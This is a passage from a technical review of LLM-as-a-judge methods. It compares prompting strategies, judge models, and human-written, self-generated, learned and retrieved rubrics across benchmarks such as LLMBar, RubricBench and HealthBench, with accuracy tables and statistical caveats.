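PrePair grew out of an analysis of wrong verdicts in *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked judges to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both answers in LLMBar's adversarial pairs before choosing one, then read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer and picked it anyway. The researchers hypothesize that seeing two answers side by side draws a judge towards features that are easy to compare, such as fluency or detail.

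PrePair therefore delays the comparison. It takes three requests:

1. The judge sees the instruction and the first answer, and writes a critique of it.
2. The judge does the same for the second answer, without seeing the first.
3. The judge sees the instruction, both answers and both critiques, and picks the better answer.

One LLMBar pair answers a question about the surface area of a cube with side 4. One response is just "96", and the other explains the general formula but never gives the area. Next to the bare number, the explanation looks more thorough. A judge that reads the explanation alone can compare it only with the instruction, so it is more likely to notice that the answer is missing.

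To check that the isolation matters, Jeong and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge wrote the same two critiques while seeing both answers. The table gives the percent accuracy on the adversarial pairs. In the last column, the judge scored each answer separately and the higher score won.

| Base model | Plain comparison | Critiques, both answers in view | PrePair | Separate scores |
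|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 70.8 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 87.8 |

Isolation produces much of the gain for the weaker models but adds nothing for GPT-4o. The two strongest models do slightly better when they simply score the answers separately.

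The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 24.48%, is relative, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from 36.1% to 54.2% counts as a 50% improvement. The average gain is 11.1 percentage points, and GPT-4o's is 0.3. On MT-Bench, where the researchers tested four of the models, PrePair changed accuracy by less than a point for two and lowered it by about three points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. *ReIFE*, a study by other researchers, also found that the method works on LLMBar, with an average gain of 8.3 points, but it found the same weakness outside LLMBar.

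### Comparing answers one aspect at a time

The two aspect-based strategies do worst on the adversarial pairs, at 42.3% and 40.8%. Both figures are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so these judges tend to choose the wrong answer.

The wording of the prompts may explain this result. The single-request prompt printed in *ReIFE* tells the judge to compare the answers on text quality, information richness, inference of the user's intention, accuracy, and completeness of instruction following. Only the last of these is close to LLMBar's criterion. Text quality and information richness are the features that make LLMBar's wrong answers attractive. An answer to a related but different question can be fluent, detailed and accurate, which lets it win on three of the five aspects. The prompt still includes the rule that an answer should contain no more than the instruction asks for, but this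 rule conflicts with the prompt's request for examples and additional information.

The version with separate requests first compares the answers on each aspect, then weighs the analyses in a final request. The rules appear only in that final request, when the judge already has several analyses that may favor the wrong answer.

A low score here is therefore not clear evidence of poor adherence, because the judge may have faithfully applied aspects that were wrong for this benchmark. On the natural pairs and MT-Bench, where richer answers are more often better, the version with separate requests scored highest of all 15 strategies. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the choice of aspects from the effect of going through them one by one. Separating them would take a run with aspects written for each instruction.

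The judge prompts of AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, three benchmarks that rank chatbots, show the same pattern. With GPT-4o as the base model, these prompts scored 83.2% to 84.0% on MT-Bench, compared with 79.8% for the baseline. On the adversarial pairs they scored only 70.2% to 78.8%, compared with the baseline's 84.5%, and on InstruSum they were five to eight points behind it. A prompt that asks broadly for the more helpful answer matches preference labels better than one that puts the instruction first, but matches compliance labels less well.

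### Which judges gain

For each base model and each dataset, the researchers took the strategy with the highest accuracy and calculated its gain over the baseline. The table gives these gains in percentage points for 7 of the 25 models. The second column gives the baseline's mean accuracy over the four datasets, in percent, and the third gives the same mean averaged over all 15 strategies.

| Base model | Baseline | All 15 strategies | Gain, natural | Gain, adversarial | Gain, MT-Bench | Gain, InstruSum | Mean gain |
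|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 84.5 | 84.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78.7 | 78.6 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 70.9 | 71.0 | 5.0 | 17.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 65.7 | 5.0 | 18.5 | 3.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 60.2 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.1 | 50.8 | 23.5 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
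| Gemma 2B | 49.6 | 50.3 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

Weaker models tend to gain more, though the tendency is moderate and has many exceptions. Across the 25 models, the rank correlation between baseline accuracy and mean gain is −0.455. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since a model that already gets 94% of the natural pairs right can gain at most six points on them.

On the adversarial pairs, mid-strength models gain most. Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-34B rise by about 18 points, while Llama-2-7B hardly changes. A plausible reason is that a judge must be able to write a sound critique or criterion before it can benefit from one. Llama-2-7B gains instead on the easy natural pairs, where its baseline accuracy was only 42.5%.

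### How choosing the best strategy inflates the gains

The mean gains in the last column overstate what a user could expect. Each one averages the gains from the best of 14 strategies on each of four datasets, and the best strategy can differ between datasets. No single prompt gives Llama-3.1-405B all of its largest gains, because it did best with a form of swapping on the natural pairs, a reference written by GPT-4o on the adversarial pairs, and PrePair on InstruSum.

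Chance adds to the problem. Each measured accuracy is the strategy's true accuracy plus some sampling error, and the highest of 14 measurements is likely to be one with a lucky error. Suppose all 14 strategies were truly no better than the baseline. If their errors are roughly normal, the best of them would still appear to gain, on average, about

1.70 × SE × √(1 − r)

where SE is the standard error of one accuracy, r is the correlation between two strategies' scores on individual pairs, and 1.70 is the expected maximum of 14 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 200 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, SE is 3.2 points. If r is 0.5, the apparent gain is 3.9 points from strategies that do nothing.

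The same calculation for each dataset gives an average of about 2.8 points for Llama-3.1-405B and 4.0 for Mistral-7B, whose accuracies are closer to 50% and therefore noisier. These are probably overestimates, because some of the 14 strategies are clearly bad and have little chance of winning, and strong judges may give more consistent verdicts across prompts than r = 0.5 implies. Llama-3.1-405B's best gain on MT-Bench, for example, was only 0.8 points. Still, selection could account for much of Llama-3.1-405B's 3.2-point gain and a good part of Mistral-7B's 9.4-point gain, though it could not explain gains of 18 points on 319 pairs.

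To estimate the gain fairly, one would choose the strategy on half of the pairs and measure its gain on the other half. Anyone could do this, because the results for all the judges are public. Without such a split, the average over all 15 strategies is a useful comparison. No model's average is more than 1.3 points above its own baseline, so someone who picked a strategy at random would usually gain nothing.

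### Which strategies transfer

PrePair has the highest average over the 25 base models. When each strategy is paired with the base model that suits it best on each dataset, PrePair comes seventh, with 85.8%. Criteria with a reference and a reference alone tie for first with 86.9%, and the baseline gets 84.8%. The exact order means little, because these figures are averages of maxima and only 1.1 points separate first place from seventh. But the researchers found the same tendency when they compared the 10 strongest base models with the 10 weakest. PrePair was clearly the best strategy for the weak group, while criteria with a reference worked better for the strong one.

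The two groups ranked the 15 strategies similarly, with a correlation of 0.807. The rankings by average accuracy and by best-case accuracy have a correlation of 0.789. Most of this second correlation comes from the two aspect-based strategies, the two discussion strategies and listing differences first, which take the last five places in both rankings. Among the other ten strategies, the correlation falls to about 0.4. A result from one judge is therefore a better guide to which strategies will fail on another judge than to which of the reasonable ones will work best.

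### Changing the prompt and changing the model

*ReIFE* also reports results for the baseline prompt with 13 proprietary models. Mean accuracy ranges from 49.6% for Gemma 2B to 85.7% for the best version of GPT-4o, a difference of 36 points, while the best prompting strategy adds 1.7 points on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair because few people would have to choose between those two models, but smaller changes of model also add more than the best strategy does. Replacing Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, a newer release of the same size, adds 4.9 points, and replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o-mini adds 14.6.

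On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4o scored 84.5% with the rules alone. In Zeng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 also needed criteria and a reference to reach 84.5% (counting every pair equally), which took three times as many requests.

As models improve, prompts have less room to raise scores on LLMBar. In early 2026, Wen and colleagues compared five judges on several benchmarks and concluded that LLMBar is approaching saturation, meaning it is becoming too easy to tell good judges apart. Their own benchmark, IF-RewardBench, was much harder. The best of 22 judges, which was based on Gemini 3 Pro, produced rankings that correlated at 0.609 with the correct ones, compared with 0.755 for human graders. The large gains on LLMBar in 2023 and 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how much prompting helps with current models or harder tasks.

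### Nine strategies in 27 languages

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tests nine prompting strategies on each of four open base models: Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B. The strategies include chain-of-thought, worked examples, giving the judge an expert role, and translating the whole prompt into the language of the answer. The judges gave about 1.07 million scores, from 1 to 5, to translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions in 27 languages.

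The researchers used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. Each source's share, η², is its sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. The judge's share reflects how much average scores differ between judges, and the strategy's share reflects how much they differ between strategies. The interaction's share reflects how much a strategy's effect varies from judge to judge. For example, a strategy that raised every judge's scores by half a point would add to the strategy's share, while one that raised one judge's scores by half a point and lowered another's by the same amount would add to the interaction's share.

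| Task | Judge's share | Strategy's share | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.056 |
| Translation | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Summarization | 0.438 | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Question answering | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.247 |
| Mathematics | 0.222 | 0.036 | 0.297 |

Across all tasks, the judge accounts for about seven times as much variation in the scores as the strategy, and the interaction between judge and strategy accounts for nearly five times as much. The interaction is larger than the strategy's own share in every task, so most of a strategy's effect on the scores depends on the judge.

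Translating the prompt is the clearest example of a change whose effect depends on the judge. Translating it from English raised Gemma's mean score by 0.83 but lowered Aya's by 0.32 and the two Qwen models' by 0.20 and 0.10. Because these changes nearly cancel out, the average rise across the four judges is only 0.05, which could be mistaken for no effect.

Gemma's scores with the plain English prompt make the interaction larger. They were unusually low, averaging 2.29 for question answering, for example, while its scores with the other strategies were normal, so almost any change to the prompt would have raised them. But effects also reverse among the other models. In Spanish and French, translating the prompt raised Aya's scores by about 0.2 and lowered those of both Qwen models by 0.6 to 0.9. The researchers verified the prompts in those two languages but not in all the others, so Aya's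 drop of 2.16 points in Yoruba may partly reflect a poor translation.

About two-thirds of the texts in this part of the study are human-written references, which are supposed to be good, and the rest are machine translations of varying quality. The analysis of variance doesn't compare the scores with human ratings, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. A judge that always answered 5 would look excellent on the references. The variance shares therefore measure how much scores shift, but are little evidence of how well the judges apply the criteria.

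A separate comparison with human ratings comes closer to that. It includes the 12,565 machine translations, which involve African languages. For four of the strategies, the table shows the rank correlation between each judge's scores and the human ratings on these translations.

| Strategy | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert role | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
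| English prompt that names the language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Translated prompt | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Translating the answer into English first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

The translated prompt gives Gemma its highest correlation and Aya its lowest. With so many translations, sampling error is only about 0.01, so this reversal reflects a real difference in the quality of the judgments. The expert-role prompt transfers better. It has the highest average (0.483) over this set and two English ones, and on the translations it ranks first or second for every judge in the table.

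Mehrabi and colleagues also found that individual judges hardly agreed on which strategies produce the highest scores. Except in translation, the average correlation between their rankings was close to zero or negative. The correlation of 0.807 in *ReIFE* is not directly comparable, because it compares averages over groups of ten models, which smooth out differences between individual models. It also concerns accuracy rather than scores, and includes several strategies that work badly for nearly every model. The two Qwen models responded similarly, with a correlation of 0.819 between their mean scores for each strategy. A strategy may transfer more reliably within a model family than between families, though one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

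### Judges from 2026

The models in both of these studies are now old. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* by Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tests ten more current reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one task, the judges saw 600 difficult exam questions, each with the verified answer and an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and decided whether Gemini's answer was correct. The researchers used three prompts: a minimal one, one with more instructions and four examples, and a long one with detailed principles, a reasoning procedure and further examples.

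Changing the prompt altered accuracy by 0.4 points on average, and changing the model altered it by 1.2. Average accuracy was 96.5%, which left little room for either to make a difference. Accuracy was this high partly because of how the items were labeled. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on an item, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct. They decided only the remaining 47 items by hand. Because 429 items were unanimous and 124 were nearly unanimous, average accuracy could not have been below 90%, even if the judges had shared many mistakes. On the 47 disputed items, changing the prompt altered accuracy by 2.1 points, and changing the model altered it by 12.7.

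The prompt had a much larger effect on the kind of mistake. With the minimal prompt, 81.3% of the wrong verdicts accepted an incorrect answer, compared with 52.4% with the long prompt. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge gives 21 wrong verdicts in 600, so the split changed from about 17 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections to 11 and 10. Nine of the ten models became stricter, so this is one of the few prompt effects that transfer widely. The change matters when a judge supplies rewards for training, because a wrongly accepted answer earns a reward.

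Prompts with similar accuracy can also produce different verdicts on individual items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompt templates on 10 questions, and the answer that won most often changed in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is tiny, and the second template also added step-by-step instructions, so the wording alone may not explain the changes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's larger test, changing the prompt reversed only 2.5% of verdicts overall but 17.5% of those on the disputed items. Changing the model reversed 36.5% of verdicts on the disputed items.

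In their other task, the same ten models rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 1,000 sentences, and the researchers compared these ratings with independent ratings from 10 to 15 people per sentence. The prompt mattered about as much as the model in this task. On a seven-point scale, changing either one shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by 0.15 points. For sentiment, the shifts were 0.05 for the prompt and 0.08 for the model.

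No model was consistently the best. Across 12 combinations of prompt and rating scale, six different models ranked first for toxicity, and GLM-5.3 ranked first in four combinations and ninth in two. *ReIFE*, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.983 between the models' ranking with the baseline prompt and their ranking over all strategies, and concluded that one prompt is enough to compare base models. That works when the models differ in ability as much as Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-405B, but when they are all good, the choice of prompt can determine which one ranks first.

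## Experiments that change who writes the criteria

On LLMBar and in *ReIFE*, adding criteria that the judge wrote itself improved a prompt with rules by less than three points on average. Those experiments can't show whether the criteria were poor or the judge used them badly. To find out, researchers keep the judge and the answers fixed and change only the source of the criteria. The judge gets no criteria, writes its own, uses criteria that a program retrieved or learned from examples, or receives a rubric written by people.

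An error in writing criteria is a missing or misstated requirement in the rubric, which would make even a perfect judge go wrong, while an error in applying them is a verdict that doesn't follow from a sound rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, also treats rubric quality and the judge's faithfulness to the rubric as separate problems.

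### RubricBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared the sources on 1,147 pairs of answers. The pairs come from existing benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, and the labels record which answer people preferred. The researchers kept a pair if it had at least one of these features:

- The instruction makes several demands, some of them unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon.
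- The worse answer looks better. It is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting, or sounds more confident or technical.
- The final answer alone doesn't settle which response is better. The researchers had several judges write out evaluations and kept examples that showed at least two kinds of reasoning error.

General chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding and science about 24% each, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%. For each instruction, expert annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no criteria, usually 4 to 6. Two annotators worked independently on each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only what both supported.

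The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns give the gain from self-generated criteria over no rubric and the further gain from human-written criteria.

| Base model | No rubric | Self-generated | Human | Gain, self-generated | Further gain, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 6.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 3.1 | 28.3 |
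| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 4.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 2.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 3.1 | 22.1 |

Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than guessing, and these two gained the most from self-generated criteria. The other five gained 1.6 to 4.4 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest of these gains could be chance, but the gains from human rubrics are far too large to be explained by chance.

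The gap was largest on the safety pairs, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones. That is a gap of 66 points, compared with 11 to 29 in the other domains. The prompt for writing the criteria probably contributed, because it specified a checklist that tests whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". If the instruction is to produce harmful content, such a checklist favors the answer that supplies it, while the human rubric requires a refusal. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a different prompt for self-generated criteria, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.0% on the same safety pairs.

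### What the rubric writers had seen

The annotators saw only the instruction when they wrote their criteria, so they couldn't have known which answer the label favored. The researchers later tested some of the rubrics, mainly those for safety and reasoning, on separate model answers to check that the criteria distinguished good answers from bad ones.

The annotators had only the instruction when they wrote the rubrics, so the gap is better evidence that they understood what the instruction required. If they had seen both answers, they could have written down the difference between them. Their rubrics would then have contained the verdict, and the gap would mostly have measured hindsight.

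The comparison still gives the human rubrics other advantages. Two experts and a reviewer worked on each one, following guidelines that explained how to find unstated requirements, while the judge had a single request. The researchers also chose pairs that tend to mislead judges. This lowers the judges' accuracy when they have no human help, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

### A plausible criterion that misses the deciding requirement

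One instruction in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The answer labeled as better asks for the interest rate and calculates nothing, while the other assumes a rate of 3% and gives a figure.

The model-generated rubric checks whether the calculation is correct under the answer's own assumptions. Suppose the second answer treats 120,000 as a single deposit with interest added once a year and calculates 120,000 × 1.03³⁰, or about 291,000. This answer passes because its arithmetic is correct, while the answer that asks for the rate fails because it contains no figure. The judge picks the wrong answer despite applying its criterion correctly.

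The human rubric instead requires an answer to point out the missing information, ask the user for it, and avoid calculating from guessed values. The missing information greatly affects the total. At 5%, the same deposit would grow to about 519,000. If the user meant 120,000 a year, the total at 3% would be about 5.7 million.

The human rubric is debatable, though. Some users would prefer an estimate with a clearly stated assumption, and the instruction doesn't rule that out. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the labels match the annotators' view of a good answer, which the judge had no way to know.

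### Separating the two kinds of error

To see how much each kind of error matters, Zhang and colleagues had both people and Gemini judge 100 of the pairs, using either the human rubrics or rubrics Gemini had written.

| Who applied the rubric | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing Gemini's rubrics with human ones added 31 points when people applied them and 29 when Gemini did. Having people apply the rubrics instead of Gemini added 9 points with the human rubrics and 7 with Gemini's. The standard errors are 3 to 5 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but on these pairs, errors in writing the rubrics clearly lowered performance much more than errors in applying them.

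Judges can still make blatant errors when applying a rubric. In one case, the human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a program. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, then chose that answer for its better explanation. In another case, the rubric was at fault because both answers about drinking water met every criterion. The judge chose the one it thought fitted healthy hydration practices better, which wasn't in the rubric.

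The self-generated rubrics behind the results in the first table averaged 15.4 criteria per instruction, about three times as many as people wrote. They covered 47.5% of the human criteria, and 72.6% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The researchers call the unmatched ones hallucinations, but a criterion absent from a short human list can still be valid.

Sampling more rubrics didn't improve accuracy. When the number increased from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at around 57%. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

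A rubric can lack a criterion because the model never generated it, or because the model generated it and then left it out. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured the two separately for legal reviews of company deals. Their system used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the documents in several ways, for example by contract clause and by stated fact, and collected a large pool of candidate criteria. On four held-out tasks, the pool covered 87.6% of the criteria that senior professionals had written. When the system chose 60 candidates without seeing the professionals' rubric, coverage fell to 34.9%. Choosing 60 with that rubric in view kept the full 87.6%, so most of the loss came from poor selection. Four tasks is a very small sample, and the model that wrote the criteria also decided which ones matched the professionals' criteria, and no person checked its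 decisions.

### One self-generation prompt, step by step

Sun and colleagues publish the prompts for their version of self-generated criteria. The first request shows the judge only the user's instruction and tells it not to answer. It then asks the judge to work in three steps:

1. Identify the type of task, the form the answer must take and any constraints stated in the instruction.
2. Outline what a strong answer needs to cover and list the most likely ways to fail.
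3. Write 4 to 7 criteria, each a question about the answer that someone could check independently.

Each criterion must come from a stated requirement, an inferred requirement or a likely failure. The judge may not reward length, polish or formatting unless the instruction asks for them. It returns the criteria with a one-sentence note on the form the answer should take.

The second request also includes the two answers. For every criterion, the judge decides whether each answer passes and which one is better, and then names an overall winner. It must not use any other criteria or declare a tie.

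On the savings question, the judge could make a mistake at step 1 by deciding that the answer must be a sum of money. Its criteria and note would then both count against a response that asks for the interest rate. The judge could correct this at step 2 by listing "assumes a rate that the user did not give" as a likely failure, but nothing forces it to.

The table compares this method with no rubric on RubricBench, in percent. The last column is for the learned criteria described below.

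| Base model | No rubric | Self-generated | Learned criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |
| Average | 57.4 | 57.3 | 80.6 |

Self-generated criteria helped two judges and hurt three, and the average didn't change. GPT-4o-mini did worse with them, whereas it gained 6.5 points in the original RubricBench study. The results differ mainly because GPT-4o-mini's baseline without a rubric was 40.2% in the original study and 56.1% in this one, although the two baseline prompts are almost identical. Neither paper explains this difference, so the 6.5-point gain isn't dependable.

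Having the judge write its own criteria lowered scores on more ordinary benchmarks. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on twelve subsets of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where it averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own criteria. Its score rose on only two subsets, including the one on precise instruction following, where it went from 67.5% to 70.2%. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that simple self-generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 13 points. A short list of criteria can make a judge miss something it would otherwise have detected, which is especially harmful when the label depends on whether the answer is correct.

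### Learning criteria from labeled pairs

Sun and colleagues argue that self-generated criteria fail because they describe good answers in general, when a judge needs criteria that distinguish two similar answers. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns such criteria from about 36,600 pairs in HelpSteer3 on which people had marked the better answer:

1. A model sees a pair with its label and proposes 2 to 6 criteria that the preferred answer meets better. The proposals from all the pairs go into a shared bank, without duplicates.
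2. A judge compares the answers on each criterion.
3. A small neural network, separate from the judge, learns which criteria to select for a given instruction, and each criterion gets a weight for its general importance.
4. The method finds pairs that the weighted criteria still get wrong or barely get right. A model writes tempting but inferior answers to the same instructions, and the method derives new criteria from them.

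After three rounds, the bank holds 1,024 criteria. For a new instruction, the method selects six before the judge sees the answers. It then calculates a margin:

F = Σ αᵢ × wᵢ × zᵢ

Here α is a criterion's relevance to the instruction and w is its general weight. The value of z is 1 if only the first answer passes the criterion, −1 if only the second passes, and 0 otherwise. The judge also says which answer is better on the criterion, which adds 0.25 to z if it prefers the first and subtracts 0.25 if it prefers the second. Suppose α × w is 0.5 for one criterion and 0.3 for another. Only the first answer passes the more important criterion, only the second passes the other, and the judge prefers the passing answer on each. The margin is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.25, so the first answer wins.

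With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this raises accuracy on RubricBench from 59.0% with self-generated criteria to 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics. Most of the improvement comes from the weights. Giving the six selected criteria equal weight reduced accuracy to 64.3%, while using only the top criterion gave 81.5%. As in the legal tasks, choosing the right criterion seems to be harder than generating it.

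The learned criteria and the human rubrics had similar accuracy but led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of these. For example, when one user asked for a self-introduction to be polished, the learned criteria favored a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric correctly required the revised text.

The method may also not close the gap elsewhere. Its training data and some of RubricBench's pairs both came from HelpSteer3. The researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the test text, but the method could still have learned the preferences of the same annotators. On the twelve other subsets, it averaged 87.2%, 0.2 points more than judging without a rubric. It gained 14.4 points on precise instruction following but lost 10.9 on safety in RewardBench 2.

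The choice of criteria is also puzzling. On RubricBench, safety criteria make up 32% of the selections, though only 7% of the pairs concern safety. Coding criteria make up less than 0.1%, though nearly a quarter of the pairs concern code. The paper doesn't explain how the method still reaches 83.4% on the coding pairs.

### Retrieving criteria from similar questions

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tests a simpler way to use human criteria. It uses HealthBench, a collection of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. For each new question, the method retrieves the 20 most similar questions from a training set and shows them, with their rubrics, to Qwen3-14B, which then writes a rubric for the new question.

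As a check, a smaller judge scored physicians' answers on a 300-question test set, once with the generated rubrics and once with the physicians' own. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Examples in the prompt | Extended reasoning while writing | Correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| 20 random | On | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| 20 similar | On | 0.495 | 0.374 |
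| 20 similar | Off | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians' rubrics | Not applicable | 1 | 0.366 |

Only 0.029 of the total gain of 0.119 comes from choosing similar examples instead of random ones. Including examples of any kind adds 0.040, and turning off extended reasoning adds 0.050. Each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the individual gains are uncertain.

The negative average score without examples suggests a basic fault in the rubrics. HealthBench gives negative points to flaws. In one published example, about a woman in labor at a rural health post, Qwen3-14B gave −5 points to "avoids suggesting any home management" of complications without professional care. Read literally, this penalizes a safe answer. Five of the ten criteria had the same fault. They totaled −17 points and the other five +17, so an answer that met all ten would score zero. With similar examples in the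 prompt, only one of twelve criteria had this fault.

Retrieval also improved the rubrics' content. The share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the generated rubric fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the share of generated criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. However, the new rubrics contained more repetition, which gives some requirements extra weight.

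Dhole also found that the retrieved examples helped judges prefer physicians' answers to deliberately bad ones. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) question this test in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, because the physicians' answers scored higher only about 60% of the time even under the physicians' own rubrics.

Their alternative is to edit an answer until it meets every criterion in a generated rubric, then count how many previously failed expert criteria it now meets. They did this for 105 HealthBench questions with rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus 5. Only Opus 5's rubrics led to a significant improvement, with the edited answers meeting 11% of the expert criteria they had failed. When they instead made the answers fail the generated rubrics, the answers also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. A self-generated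 rubric may therefore be good enough to detect that a model has become worse, but a poor target for training a model to improve.

### Using one model's criteria with another

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) presents GER-Eval, a test of how models write and apply their own criteria. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, each wrote criteria for dialogue, general instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each set covered a whole task rather than a single instruction. The researchers conclude that the criteria work consistently within a model but that models agree much less with one another.

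Agreement between models depends on the task. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that GER-Eval's intraclass correlation between models, where 1 is perfect agreement, is 0.7 to 0.8 for dialogue but less than 0.2 for biomedical summaries.

The criteria may not have caused the low figure. When Siro and colleagues gave the models human-written criteria, the models' scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and general instructions, but below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. The models evidently struggled to apply criteria to the biomedical texts, no matter who wrote the criteria.

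Consistency within a model is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers compared each model's scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. Only 8 of the 20 correlations in their table are above 0.8, although they say most are.

Support Vector Rubrics tests transfer more directly, because GPT-OSS-120B generated all the criteria and four other models used them without retraining. Those models reached accuracies of 77.4% to 82.4%, close to GPT-OSS-120B's 82.8%. Criteria can therefore transfer well between judges, at least when human labels are used to select and weight them.

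### Optimizing judge prompts automatically

An optimizer can also rewrite the judge's criteria by trial and error, keeping the version that agrees best with human scores. As with picking the best strategy in *ReIFE*, the gain should be measured on items that weren't used to make the choice. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) does this by presenting items in sequence and having the judge score each one before the optimizer can learn from it.

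The test used streams of 500 turns from German and English customer-service conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The optimizer ran six times during each stream. In one method, GPT-5.4 received past items with their human scores and wrote twelve new versions of the rubric. The optimizer tested these and the current version on a separate batch of past items and kept the best.

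The researchers selected six methods for each judge and tested them on streams in which the mix of human scores changed abruptly after item 214. Compared with the unchanged starting prompt, these methods reduced the average error by 8% to 33% with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge and by 30% to 44% with Gemma 4. These figures may be somewhat too high because the researchers selected the methods using data from the same benchmark.

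With GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version of the rubric-writing method had 54% less error than the starting prompt just before the change in the scores, 8% more just after it, and 32% less by the end. Some of the reduction in error may have come from the new rubrics reflecting which scores were common, which does not make the judge follow the criteria any better.

The best settings also differed between the judges. Only two of 23 configurations balanced error and cost efficiently for both GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4, so a user would have to repeat the search after changing the judge.

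## Experiments that give the judge a reference answer

Criteria that a judge generates itself often omit the requirement that decides which answer is better. A reference answer instead conveys the requirements through an example that is supposed to meet them.

### How a reference helps and how it misleads

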